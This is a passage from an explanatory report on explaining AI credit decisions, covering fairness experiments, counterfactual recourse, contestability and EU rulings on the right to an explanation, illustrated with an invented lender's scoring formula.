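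The incentives probably matter too. Black hosts in the data charged less for similar listings, so participants could earn more by following the model's use of race. An explanation that showed race lowering the price was useful to them, whether or not they thought using race was fair.

### A result in favour of explanations

In the newest and most encouraging experiment, *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people in the United States to grant or deny parole in invented cases adapted from the COMPAS data. Everyone made some decisions alone, some with an AI recommendation, and some with a recommendation and a chart of the AI's racial bias. The chart showed the size and direction of the overall bias and how much each input contributed to it. The chart is closer to Goyal and colleagues' disclosure than to an ordinary attribution,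 because it gives information about groups and not just about the case being decided.

For each participant, the team calculated the absolute difference between the rates at which that participant denied parole to Black and white candidates. The average difference was 27.1 percentage points for unaided decisions, 18.8 with AI recommendations and 14.4 with the chart. The equivalent gap between men and women fell from 22.9 to 18.8 and then 11.7. Accuracy stayed at about 60% in all three conditions. Most of the fairness measures showed a statistically significant improvement over unaided decisions, but the team describes the chart's advantage over plain recommendations as marginal.

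The researchers simulated the AI in this study. They balanced its recommendations so that it was right half the time and treated every group alike, and they generated the charts with random numbers. This gave them good control over what people saw, but the charts showed a bias that the recommendations did not have. Nobody could have used the information in them to make better decisions. Daish and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know why the charts had an effect.

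There may be a simpler reason for the falling gaps. Participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with recommendations and 32 with charts. When someone makes only a few decisions, chance alone produces large differences between groups. Suppose people flip a fair coin for every decision and see n candidates of each race. The average gap between the two denial rates, ignoring its direction, is:

(2n)! / [ (n!)² × 4ⁿ ]

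With four candidates of each race, this is 70/256, or 27.3%. The other conditions work out as follows:

| Condition | Candidates of each race | Average gap from coin flips | Racial gap in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 4 | 27.3 points | 27.1 points |
| AI recommendation | 8 | 19.6 points | 18.8 points |
| Recommendation and bias chart | 16 | 14.0 points | 14.4 points |

The match is so close that people who were equally unbiased, or equally erratic, in all three conditions could have produced almost the same results. Daish and colleagues report that a simulation they ran before the study showed no significant effect from the unequal numbers of decisions. That is hard to reconcile with this calculation, at least for the racial gap in denials. They could largely settle the question by repeating the analysis with eight decisions from each condition.

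Another of the study's results may have a similar problem. The share of parole denials that were correct, meaning that the person did reoffend, rose from 45% without AI to 53% with recommendations and 63% with charts. But half the candidates in each condition had reoffended, so anyone who was right about most cases must also have been right about most of their denials. An average of 45% alongside 60% accuracy therefore suggests that participants who denied parole very few times distorted the average.

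This experiment is weak evidence that bias charts make decisions fairer, particularly for a lender whose model really is biased. But the charts may still work. Telling people about measured differences between groups is sensible, and Goyal and colleagues' results give some reason to try it.

### Why explanations may not help

Researchers have suggested several reasons why explanations can fail to make decisions fairer, or can even make them worse. One is that details make a recommendation more persuasive. Goyal and colleagues suspect that explanations helped people rationalise the model's unfair predictions, and participants' comments support this. Some who saw explanations of the university model defended a prediction of late repayment by writing that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college". The team had chosen universities with similar rankings, so these participants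 had probably taken the model's low weight as a sign that the college was worse. Even after learning about the bias, one participant wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

Explanations may also fail because they take effort to use. They often don't reduce overreliance, which means agreeing with an AI even when it is wrong. In *Explanations can reduce overreliance on ai systems during decision-making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue that people choose strategically whether to engage with an explanation, and found situations in which explanations did reduce overreliance. If they are right, a loan officer with a long queue and no reward for catching mistakes will probably skip the explanation, while an officer with more time might use it well.

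Effort cannot explain everything, however. The people who saw gendered words in Schoeffer and colleagues' experiment clearly noticed them and reacted. But the words gave them only a reason to distrust the model in general, and no way to tell which of its answers were wrong. To spot a wrong answer, a loan officer usually needs information the model lacks, such as a letter confirming that the applicant has just got a better job.

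These reasons for the failures are plausible, but none of the experiments on biased models tested them against each other. The participants were also members of the public, who may behave differently from trained staff. But expertise does not guarantee that explanations will help. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of medical research, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw an AI's predictions, and to 88.5% when they also saw an explanation, but the further gain was not statistically significant. That study measured accuracy, not fairness, so it does not show how experts respond to a biased model.

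It is unclear how far the results apply to language models, because the explanations in the experiments on biased models were mostly charts, highlighted words and short standard sentences. A language model's fluent rationale might persuade people more, or it might make a bad reason easier to spot.

### A test for the deployer

With results this dependent on the task and the type of explanation, a lender that relies on its officers to correct the model should test them on its own cases. It could do so as follows:

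1. Choose loans that the lender made before it introduced the model. The lender knows who repaid these loans, even where the model would have refused them. Include enough defaulters, and enough mistakes by the model in both directions, from each group.
2. Assign officers at random to four conditions: no AI, the model's recommendation, the recommendation with an explanation, and the recommendation with its measured approval and error rates for each group. If the lender plans to show explanations and group figures together, add a fifth condition with both.
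3. Give every officer the same number of cases from each group, so that chance affects all the conditions equally.
4. Include pairs of applications that differ only in the postcode or another suspected proxy. Keep the two versions apart, or give them to different officers, so that the comparison isn't obvious.
5. Ask about fairness only after the last decision, as Schoeffer and colleagues did, because the question itself could change how people decide.
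6. Compare approval rates and error rates between groups, and count corrective and detrimental overrides separately for each group.

Suppose the model would approve 76 of 100 past borrowers from group A and 56 of 100 from group B. Of the 44 it would refuse in group B, 20 repaid their loans and 24 defaulted. If the officers overrule only refusals in group B, the average results might look like this:

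| What officers see | Group A approved | Group B approved | B's rate divided by A's | Wrong refusals in B overruled | Right refusals in B overruled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 72 | 62 | 0.86 | – | – |
| Recommendation | 76 | 60 | 0.79 | 2 of 20 | 2 of 24 |
| Recommendation and explanation | 76 | 58 | 0.76 | 1 of 20 | 1 of 24 |
| Recommendation and group figures | 76 | 70 | 0.92 | 7 of 20 | 7 of 24 |

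The first two rows show that the model makes the officers' decisions less equal. The lender would miss this if it only compared different ways of presenting the model. Explanations make the ratio slightly worse, and would still do so even if the officers who saw them gave the model the highest fairness ratings.

The group figures bring the ratio close to 1, but the last two columns suggest why the lender shouldn't celebrate yet. A simple measure of how well officers choose is:

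share of wrong refusals overruled − share of right refusals overruled

Officers who choose at random score about zero, and officers who overrule every wrong refusal and no right ones score 100 points. Here the officers overrule 35% of wrong refusals and 29% of right ones, so they score 6 points. They approve more people from group B but can barely tell which refusals were mistakes. The lender would probably do better to repair the model, or to give officers information that the model doesn't have.

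A small test can miss a real effect. To compare two percentages, a common rule of thumb is that each condition needs about 16 × p × (1 − p) / d² decisions, where p is the typical approval rate and d is the difference the lender wants to detect. For an approval rate of 60% and a difference of 5 points, that is about 1,500 decisions on group B in each condition, and more if each officer's decisions tend to be alike. A lender with only a dozen officers will struggle to reach that number, so even if it finds no significant difference, the explanations may still be harmful.

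## Testing whether the refused person can change or challenge the decision

If the loan officer lets the refusal stand, the applicant could still seek recourse or contest the decision. Seeking recourse means accepting the decision as correct and trying to get a better one next time, while contesting it means asking the lender to reverse it now because it was a mistake.

Huang and Grote (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that recourse and contesting a decision require different information. For recourse, people need to know about things they can change, such as their income. To contest a decision, they often need to know about things they can't easily change, such as race or age, because the lender may not be entitled to use them. A single counterfactual explanation can rarely serve both purposes. Recourse advice can also mislead, because it implies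 that the applicant is responsible for improving the result even when the lender made the mistake.

### How software finds a counterfactual

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed counterfactual explanations as a way to help people without revealing how a model works inside. In their example, a lender refuses someone who earns £30,000 a year but would have accepted them at £45,000. The software looks for the "closest possible world", meaning the smallest change to the inputs that gives the desired output. It solves this problem:

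min over x′, max over λ: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the applicant's actual inputs, x′ is an altered version, f(x′) is the model's output for that version, y′ is the desired output and d is the distance between x and x′. The first term penalises outputs far from y′, and the second penalises large changes to the inputs. λ sets the weight of the first term, and in practice the software raises λ until f(x′) is close enough to y′.

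Suppose the lender's software may change only income, and measures distance in thousands of euros. A raise of δ thousand euros gives the refused applicant a score of 40 + 20δ, and the target is 60, so the software minimises:

λ × (20δ − 20)² + δ

The minimum is at δ = 1 − 1/(800λ). If λ is 0.01, the suggested raise is 875 euros, which gives a score of 57.5. If λ is 0.1, it is 987.50 euros, which gives 59.75. Larger values of λ bring the suggested raise closer to 1,000 euros. An applicant who followed the second suggestion would still fall just short of the passing score, so the lender should check each suggestion against its real decision rule before sending it to anyone.

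With more inputs, which counterfactual is closest depends on how the lender scales them. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, note that most methods use shortcuts, such as evolutionary algorithms, and return a counterfactual that is close but not necessarily the closest.

Searching for a counterfactual takes little compute and works on any model because it uses only the model's outputs. It also requires no knowledge of cause and effect. Wachter and colleagues define a counterfactual as a change to some inputs while all the others stay constant, and they offer it as guidance about the current model. When a letter simply advises someone to earn 1,000 euros more, it is easy to forget that the advice assumes the other inputs and the model stay the same.

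### When following the advice doesn't work

Suppose the applicant finds a job that pays 4,000 euros, but it is in another city, and the only affordable flat there also has a flagged postcode. Years at the address fall to zero, so the score is 80 + 0 − 30 = 50. The lender refuses the loan again, although the applicant now earns the income specified in the letter.

Huang and Grote describe a 2021 proposal by Karimi and colleagues to model how the inputs affect each other and recommend the easiest action for the applicant instead of the nearest counterfactual. Using such a model, the lender might advise the applicant to seek a raise in the present job, or to take the new job only at 4,500 euros or more if it means moving. But the lender would need to know a lot about how people's jobs, homes and savings are connected, and it may have no data on this.

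The lender can change too. If the applicant stays at the same address and gets the raise, but the lender has meanwhile increased its pass mark to 65, the promised score of 60 is too low, even with the two extra points for another year at the address. *Setting the Right Expectations* (2023) uses the term "unfortunate counterfactual event", taken from earlier research, for advice that was correct when given but no longer works after a model update.

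*Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild* (2020) proves that, on average, advice that takes less effort to follow is at least as likely to stop working after a model update as advice that takes more. The smallest change that would get an applicant approved puts them right at the pass mark, so they would be refused again if the lender became any stricter.

One solution is to build a margin into the advice. *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse* (Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju, 2021) introduces a method called ROAR, which looks for advice that would still work after plausible changes to the model, and proves a limit on how much extra effort this requires. The invented lender could similarly recommend an income of 4,250 euros, which would still be enough at a pass mark of 65.

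*RecourseBench* (2026) reports a reproduction of ROAR in which 36 of 72 measurements came within 15% of the original figures. The average rates at which ROAR's advice kept working mostly matched, but the figures for how hard it was to follow often did not. *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) found that even robust methods become more fragile over time, especially when the underlying trend is strong. This matters because people can need months to reduce their debts or find better work.

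Advice to refused applicants can fail because people follow it. If a lender can make only a fixed number of loans and many refused applicants improve their scores, the pass mark has to rise. Jabbari (2026), in *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition*, simulated this with four real datasets on income and credit and two artificial ones. In the standard set-up, the decision-maker accepted the top 40% of people, advised the rest, and then reset the pass mark so that it still accepted 40%. When everyone who could reach the old pass mark did just enough to reach it, they put in the effort to change but did hardly better than if nobody had changed anything.

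Allowing larger changes helped more refused people succeed, but it took much more effort. On one dataset of Californian incomes, Jabbari raised the limit on each person's change from 0.25 to 1.5 units. When each person had a personal target, the share of refused people who then succeeded rose from 9.6% to 51.4%, while the average effort rose from 0.05 to 1.11 units. Giving everyone the same target achieved about the same success with an average effort of 0.61 units.

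When the number of places is fixed, only some of the people refused can later succeed. If a lender can accept only 40% of people, at most two thirds of the 60% it refused can later be accepted (0.4 / 0.6), and each of them takes someone else's place. This limit doesn't apply to lenders that can lend to everyone who qualifies, so it probably matters more for university places or subsidised housing than for ordinary bank loans.

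A lender can test its advice fairly easily by taking the refusal letters it sent a year ago, changing each applicant's inputs as it recommended, and running them through today's model and pass mark. The share of applicants who would now get a loan shows how well the advice has lasted. This test keeps every other input fixed, so it would miss an applicant who had also moved house. To find such cases, the lender has to count how many people it refused again after they followed its advice and reapplied.

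### Unequal costs

Even advice that works may demand more from one group than from another. Consider applicants who earn 2,000 euros a month and have lived at their address for five years. Those with an unflagged postcode score 50 and need a raise of 500 euros to reach the original pass mark of 60. Those with a flagged postcode score 20 and need 2,000 euros. If flagged postcodes are as common among these applicants as in their groups overall, the average raise they need is:

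Group A: 0.9 × 500 + 0.1 × 2,000 = 650 euros

Group B: 0.4 × 500 + 0.6 × 2,000 = 1,400 euros

Each applicant sees only their own figure, but the lender could easily compare the averages if it knew the applicants' ethnic groups.

Jabbari found a different inequality in a simulation based on American census data. Among refused people who could have reached the old pass mark, the method that chose whom to advise recommended action to 83.9% of men and 66.7% of women. Compared with doing nothing, the advice raised the acceptance rate of refused men by 23.1 percentage points and that of refused women by 11.4. Women's average effort was lower (0.161 units against 0.276 for men), partly because fewer of them received advice. Per unit of effort, the gain was about 84 points for men and 71 for women.

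The method was designed to get as many people accepted as possible for the least total effort. Fairness was not part of that goal, and the method had no instruction to treat men and women differently. The people were simulated and followed every recommendation perfectly, so the figures are weak evidence of how large the gap would be at a real lender. They are still a good reason for a lender to check who receives advice as well as how much effort the advice requires.

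### What makes a decision contestable

For someone who thinks the lender got it wrong, better recourse advice is beside the point. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that researchers have neglected contesting partly because nobody had defined it precisely enough to work on. Their definitions compare three versions of a decision, where 1 means approval and 0 means refusal:

- The normatively correct decision follows the truth: d* = 1 if the applicant would repay.
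- The epistemically correct decision follows the real odds: d(x) = 1 if P(repays | x) > τ, where x is the applicant's true details and τ is the probability of repayment that the lender requires.
- The actual decision follows the model's estimate of those odds, calculated from whatever details the lender has on file.

A refusal is normatively contestable if the applicant would have repaid the loan, and epistemically contestable if the applicant's true details give a probability of repayment above the lender's threshold, τ. Suppose τ is 80%. An applicant with a real probability of 85%, whom the model put at 70%, could contest the refusal on epistemic grounds. An applicant with a real probability of 75% who would have repaid could contest it only on normative grounds, and that claim is almost impossible to prove because the loan was never made.

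Both definitions hold the lender to its own standards. This is practical because most disputes never reach a court, so the two sides have to negotiate. A lender that wants to lend to people who will repay can hardly object to evidence that someone will. But the definitions do not cover an applicant who thinks the standard itself is unfair. If flagged postcodes do predict default, the postcode penalty could be epistemically correct and still be discriminatory. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that people can contest decisions on such ethical grounds, but leave these aside because other researchers have studied them at length.

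### Errors somewhere nearby

People often contest a decision because an explanation conflicts with common sense. For instance, they expect similar applicants to get the same answer, or expect that requesting a larger loan won't improve their chances. A model that Freiesleben and colleagues trained on German credit data violated both expectations. It refused an applicant who asked to borrow 1,344 but would have accepted the same person if they had asked for 1,382.

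Almost anyone would conclude that something is wrong with this model. But the counterfactual shows only that the model is wrong about at least one of the two requests, and the mistake might be the hypothetical approval rather than the actual refusal. Freiesleben and colleagues call this "somewhere contestability" because the counterfactual shows an error near the applicant's case, but not necessarily in it.

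A simplified version of one of their proofs shows how this can happen. Suppose a lender approves anyone whose estimated chance of repaying is above 50%, and its model doubles every probability below 50%. An applicant with a real chance of 20% gets an estimate of 40%, and the lender rightly refuses. A similar applicant with a real chance of 26% gets an estimate of 52%, and the lender wrongly approves. The refused applicant can truthfully say that a slightly different application would have been approved, but fixing the error would mean refusing the other applicant too.

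LIME supports an even weaker conclusion. If it gives an input a weight in the wrong direction, and its simple model fits the lender's model closely enough, then some of the lender's estimates for similar applicants must be wrong, but every decision could still be right. For example, the lender's model might estimate a 90% chance of repaying for someone whose real chance is 55%, and 80% for someone whose real chance is 60%. The model ranks the two applicants in the wrong order, but if the lender requires a 50% chance, it is right to approve both.

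The same problem affects Anchors, a method that looks for conditions under which the model almost always gives similar people the same decision. One model in the study refused everyone who had a certain type of checking account and wanted a loan for more than 31 months. An applicant might reply that people with substantial savings should get such loans. If the applicant is right, the model is wrong to refuse someone who meets those conditions and has substantial savings, but that person may not be the applicant.

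The proofs assume that people's expectations are correct. If they aren't, the conflict shows nothing. Non-smooth decisions can be legitimate. For example, a lender may have to refuse a 17-year-old and accept an otherwise identical 18-year-old.

The loan-amount example is weaker evidence about real lenders. It came from a decision tree that the researchers allowed to grow without limit. The tree was 68% accurate, while approving everyone would have been 70% accurate. The researchers also chose the refusal with the closest counterfactual. But the logic does not depend on the example, and it also applies to good models.

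### Evidence that can reverse a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that bear on the applicant's own case.

**Equally good models that disagree.** Developers make many arbitrary choices when they train a model, such as the random seed. Different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about particular people. Suppose the lender trains 100 such models, and 35 approve the applicant while 65 refuse. If approval is correct, 65 models are wrong, and if refusal is correct, 35 are. So for a model picked at random from this set:

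P(wrong about this applicant) ≥ min(share approving, share refusing) = 35%

The 35% figure describes how often the lender's training process would misjudge this applicant, not the chance that this refusal was wrong. If refusal is the correct outcome, the lender's decision was correct regardless of that rate. The lender could also reply that most of its models agree with it. Disagreement among models therefore seems to be a better argument for having a person review the case than for reversing the decision automatically. Training the extra models costs money. A lender could also choose models that happen to agree, so Freiesleben and colleagues recommend sampling them at random, without reference to the applicant's details.

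The lender may have used wrong data. Suppose the refused applicant has lived at the same address for 16 years, but the lender recorded five because the applicant signed a new lease five years ago. The correct score is 60 + 32 − 30 = 62, so the lender should have approved the loan.

The applicant could not learn this from the letter about earning 4,000 euros. That letter accurately describes what the formula does with the recorded data, and the applicant could spend a year seeking a raise that was never necessary. If the letter had said instead that 15 years at the address would have been enough, the applicant would have spotted the mistake immediately. But the lender does not know which of its records are wrong, so it cannot know which counterfactual to send.

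This is probably the strongest of the three kinds of evidence. If the applicant proves the true figure and the lender's own model then approves the loan, the lender can defend its refusal only by arguing that its model is unreliable.

**Overruling facts.** The applicant may have relevant evidence that the model never considers, such as a record of repaying a larger loan on time. Nobody can rerun the model with this information, so the applicant has to persuade a person that it matters. Freiesleben and colleagues suggest that lenders should be most willing to listen when the model is not very accurate or is uncertain about the case.

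They also offer a proof that, for ideal models, using more evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions. This is true if the lender requires a 50% chance of repayment, but not always if it requires more. Suppose 100 applicants each have an 81% chance of repaying and the lender requires 80%. It approves them all and makes 19 mistakes on average. New evidence shows that 50 of them have an 83% chance and the other 50 have a 79% chance. The lender now refuses the second group and makes an average of 8.5 wrong approvals and 39.5 wrong refusals, for a total of 48 mistakes.

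The extra evidence still helps the lender, which the argument depends on. Requiring an 80% chance of repayment makes sense if a default costs the lender four times as much as a missed good loan, and with those weights the total cost falls from 76 to 73.5. The evidence may not help applicants as a group, though an individual with good evidence still has every reason to submit it.

### Which errors a counterfactual can reveal

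Huang and Grote are somewhat more optimistic about counterfactuals, largely because they set a lower standard. They count a decision as contestable if the applicant has enough evidence to trigger a review, even if that evidence isn't enough to overturn the decision, so evidence of an error "somewhere nearby" may sometimes be enough.

Huang and Grote think counterfactuals are most useful for showing discrimination. Suppose an employer's model would have offered a candidate an interview if he had been white, with everything else unchanged. The model's dependence on race is itself the problem, not a clue to an error that could be elsewhere. They argue that the candidate should be able to use this counterfactual even if another one involved a smaller change, and even if the model treats the groups equally on average.

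In many cases, a counterfactual alone does not prove discrimination. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, brought a discrimination claim after employers turned him down for low-skilled service jobs based partly on personality tests. A counterfactual could have shown that a better test score would have got him an interview, but he would still have needed to show that his illness affected the score and had little to do with how well he could do the job. Similarly, the postcode counterfactual proves little for the refused loan applicant without figures on who lives in flagged postcodes.

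Counterfactuals can also help people show that a generally accurate model is wrong about them, if they know enough about the subject. Huang and Grote imagine a model that predicts a high risk of chronic fatigue for a vegan patient and would not have done so if he ate meat. The pattern is reasonable because vegan diets tend to contain less iron. But this patient has thalassemia, a condition in which people tend to have too much iron, so the usual reasoning doesn't apply to him. He can learn from the counterfactual that the prediction depended on his diet, but he needs medical knowledge to see why that is a mistake in his case.

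Huang and Grote agree with Freiesleben and colleagues that counterfactuals are a poor tool for finding data errors. They give the example of a woman whose bank miscalculates her debt-to-income ratio. She would discover the mistake only if her counterfactual happened to mention the ratio. The bank could instead show her the record and ask whether it is right.

Even for discrimination, one counterfactual is rarely enough. A model might reject a Black woman, and still reject her if she were white or if she were a man, but accept her if she were a white man. To rule out discrimination, someone has to test every combination of changes to these attributes. With k yes-or-no attributes there are 2ᵏ − 1 combinations, so two attributes require 3 tests and ten require 1,023.

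### Letting applicants question the model

Huang and Grote propose letting people put a limited number of their own queries to the model, with help from a case worker who knows the model and the law. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend a very similar approach, which they call "what-if" access. Applicants would no longer depend on the lender to choose a revealing counterfactual.

In the loan case, the best first query is the applicant's own true details. If the model approves a loan on those details, at least one of the lender's records must be wrong, and the applicant doesn't need to know in advance which one. Further queries could change the postcode, or the ethnic group if the lender's system accepts it as an input.

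The most obvious drawback is that people could use their queries to copy the model. If the lender returns scores, the applicant can work out the model's entire formula from the original score of 40 and three more: 60 with 1,000 euros more income, 42 with one more year at the address, and 70 with an unflagged postcode. Yes-or-no answers reveal much less. If the income at which the decision changes lies between 3,000 and 8,000 euros, it would take nine such answers just to find it to within 10 euros. A complex model would be harder to copy, although many applicants could pool their answers.

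Huang and Grote also warn that queries could reveal sensitive information about other people. Technical protections work only if the number of queries is limited, which makes a wronged applicant less likely to find the relevant evidence. People might also use what they learn to manipulate their applications, which tends to be easier for those who are already well off. Case workers are also expensive. Huang and Grote leave open how far these drawbacks are worth accepting.

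These objections apply much more to open-ended questioning than to a lender showing applicants the data it used and rerunning the model on corrected details. Doing this reveals very little about the model and needs few extra staff, and it would have been enough for the applicant with 16 years at the same address. Finding discrimination takes more queries and expertise, so an auditor or regulator with wider access may be better placed to do it than each applicant separately.

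### Explanations that discourage appeals

All of this assumes that people who receive an explanation will act on it. In *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026) asked nine doctors and five teachers what they would do with information from an AI system in imagined cases about drug doses and course placements. The researchers recorded 60 different actions that relied on 12 kinds of information. Some were practical, such as phoning a pharmacist or messaging a colleague, but others were only changes of mind. When asked what effect information about the model's variables would have, one doctor replied, "I think I would trust the application more."

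The interviews show what professionals say they would do, which may differ from what they do. They also did not include anyone subject to a decision. More trust may be useful for a doctor choosing a dose, but it could keep someone with grounds to contest a refusal from trying.

One experiment suggests that explaining an AI-assisted decision can make people less inclined to appeal it. According to ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release from November 2026, researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 British adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group received no explanation, another learned how the AI worked, and a third learned how it had reached its recommendation. On a seven-point scale, confidence that the process was reliable was 2.82 without an explanation and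 4.22 with one. The intention to appeal was 5.26 without an explanation, 4.46 among people who learned how the AI worked, and 4.33 among those who learned how it had reached its recommendation.

The researchers attribute most of the increase in trust to people feeling that the court respected them. Research on hiring is consistent with this. In *Rejected by an AI?*, people rated the fairness of the process behind an AI rejection at 1.70 without an explanation and 2.10 with one. They rated an unexplained rejection by a human at 2.12, about the same as an explained rejection by AI.

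Participants in the court experiment had no real case at stake, so it measures what people think they would do. Stronger evidence is scarce. Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of evaluations, found no study in a British justice setting of how AI-assisted decisions had affected the people concerned.

Fewer appeals are a benefit if the decisions were right, because hopeless appeals cost everyone time, money and worry. They are a harm if the decisions were wrong. The results in the press release don't separate the two, and neither does a lender that only counts its appeals. Suppose the invented lender refuses 100 people, 20 of them wrongly, and tries three kinds of letter:

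| What the lender sends | Wrongly refused people who appeal (of 20) | Rightly refused people who appeal (of 80) | All appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| A reassuring description of the model | 6 | 24 | 30 |
| The data it used about the applicant | 16 | 24 | 40 |

The reassuring description discourages applicants with and without a case equally, and 14 of the 20 wrong refusals go unchallenged. A manager might well call it a success because it produces the fewest appeals. Showing applicants the data also discourages those with no case, but it helps most of those wrongly refused to find the mistake.

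*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), which is about American government agencies, argues that an explanation should give the actual reasons for a decision, not a justification designed to discourage appeals. It adds that officials who write their own explanations can also design them to discourage appeals, and that this is hard to catch. It also suggests using the system that explains a decision to help people appeal, for example by telling them the deadlines and what further evidence would strengthen their case. A lender could easily put the same information in its refusal letters.

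Some people would object that the table treats an appeal by a rightly refused person as a pure waste. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* (2025) examines utilitarian and dignity-based theories, among others, of why fair procedures matter. On a utilitarian view, an appeal is worthwhile mainly if it might correct an error. If dignity matters in its own right, people may have good reason to want a hearing even when they are going to lose. That gives courts more reason than lenders to worry about a fall in appeals, though people who don't appeal a lender's decision aren't necessarily satisfied with it.

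The lender can find out which row of the table it is in before it sends real letters. It could ask volunteers to represent invented applicants, give them full details of the applicants' circumstances, and plant in some of its files a mistake that changes the decision. It would assign the letters at random, pay volunteers for successful appeals, charge them a little for unsuccessful ones, and count how many people in each group appeal. It should also send these appeals through its normal review process without telling reviewers which files contain mistakes. A reviewer who only reruns the formula on the recorded five years will get 40 again, however good the applicant's evidence is.

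## Comparing the explanation with what the law requires

A reviewer who reruns the formula checks only whether the lender followed its own rule. The law can also limit which rules a lender may use. The calculation "60 + 10 − 30 = 40" is a complete technical explanation of the refusal, but it doesn't establish whether a lender may legally take 30 points off someone's score for living in a flagged postcode.

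In the European Union, whether a lender may penalise applicants for living in certain postcodes depends partly on the Race Equality Directive of 2000. Under the directive, a neutral rule that puts people of one ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it serves a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. To defend the penalty, the lender would need evidence that people in flagged postcodes default more often than other people with the same income and years at their address. It would also have to show that a less harmful measure, such as records of missed payments, could not achieve the same aim. Even a faithful feature attribution does not contain this evidence.

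### Explaining a decision and justifying it

In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, Górski (2026) argues that a refused borrower needs a justification more than a technical explanation. Górski draws on a distinction from the philosophy of science between how someone reached a conclusion and which reasons support it. We expect a judge to give the facts, the relevant law and an argument that connects them, not a description of which neurons fired during the case. Similarly, a court may follow an expert's opinion, but it cannot give "the expert said so" as its whole reason. Górski thinks a bank that relies on a credit score should meet the same standard.

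On this view, model weights and SHAP shares resemble the judge's neurons. Developers created them to improve models, and Górski cites research in which lawyers shown the output of such methods were unsure what to make of it. A company that sends this output to customers may comply with a duty to explain without telling them anything they can use, which Górski calls a "regulatory fiction".

Górski is right that technical explanations leave something out, but a justification alone can also mislead. The lender could write that 3,000 euros a month is too little for this loan under its responsible lending policy. The letter would state a fact, cite a rule and connect the two, but it would be false, because the lender approves people with the same income and time at their address if their postcode is unflagged. Discovering this requires a technical test, in which someone changes the postcode and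 runs the model again.

The comparison with judges also has limits. A judge has no stake in the result, hears both sides, and gives reasons that a higher court can review, whereas a lender is a party to the dispute. Górski describes a good justification as persuasive, but an applicant should be wary of a persuasive letter from a party with something to hide.

In *Loomis v. Wisconsin* (2016), an American case that Górski mentions, a justification replaced an explanation. The courts accepted that the workings of COMPAS could stay secret because the judge had separate reasons for the sentence. Those reasons may have been good, but the defendant could not check how COMPAS had calculated the score.

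Górski suggests that language models could eventually write justifications from the facts of a case and the output of explanation methods, with a layer of logical rules to guard against invented claims. Such a justification would be a rationale, so it would have the same faithfulness problems as other rationales.

A lender should therefore provide both an explanation and a justification. A reviewer can then check that every reason in the justification affected the output, and that every input that affected the output is justified. The income letter fails the second check because it doesn't justify using the postcode.

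### The right to an explanation in European data protection law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can at least ask for a human to intervene, put their side and contest the decision.

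Article 15(1)(h) lets the person ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Scholars long disagreed about whether this gave people a right to an explanation, partly because the regulation uses the word "explanation" only in its preamble. National courts often read the duty narrowly. According to Górski, an appeal court in Amsterdam required companies to disclose only the general weight of each factor across all cases. Those weights can be a poor guide to a single decision. A model might give income half the weight overall and still refuse someone mainly because of their credit history.

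Two rulings by the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, have since strengthened the right.

The first ruling settled who has to explain a credit score that one company calculates and another uses. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scored her. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the details as trade secrets and argued that its customers made the decisions. In December 2023 the Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the agency could say it hadn't made the decision, while the lender could say it didn't know how the score worked.

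The second ruling, the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), dealt with what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a woman identified as CK a contract costing 10 euros a month, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When CK asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". The information it sent her, including a score, even suggested that her credit standing was very good.

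An Austrian court had already ruled that this was not enough, but another court then had to work out what Dun & Bradstreet should provide. It appointed an expert, who recommended disclosing:

- the personal data that went into each factor
- the mathematical formula
- the value CK received for each factor
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value

The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, to check whether the account was accurate.

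The Court did not adopt this list. It held that CK had a "genuine right to an explanation" of how the system worked and the result it produced in her case. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, concisely and in plain language, so that she can understand which of her data it used. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a Court of Justice press release about the judgment, adds that she should also be able to understand how the company used those data.

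The explanation is meant to help someone give their view and contest the decision. Sending only a complex formula, such as an algorithm, or a detailed description of every step doesn't satisfy this duty, because information they can't understand doesn't help them do either. The duty still applies however complex the algorithm is. The invented lender's formula is short enough to fit in a letter, so the lender could probably include it along with an explanation.

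The words "actually applied" seem to make faithfulness a legal requirement for post hoc explanations, at least for the main points. If LIME's simple model often disagrees with the lender's model near the applicant's case, a letter based on the simple model describes a procedure that the lender did not apply. A SHAP explanation avoids that problem, but someone still has to choose the baseline, and the judgment does not address that choice.

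The Court suggested that, for a credit profile, it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation. But a letter with only the sentence "an income of 4,000 euros would have been enough" would leave out that the lender used the postcode, so it should fail the requirement to make clear which data went into the decision. A safer letter would list all three inputs and how changing each one would have affected the result.

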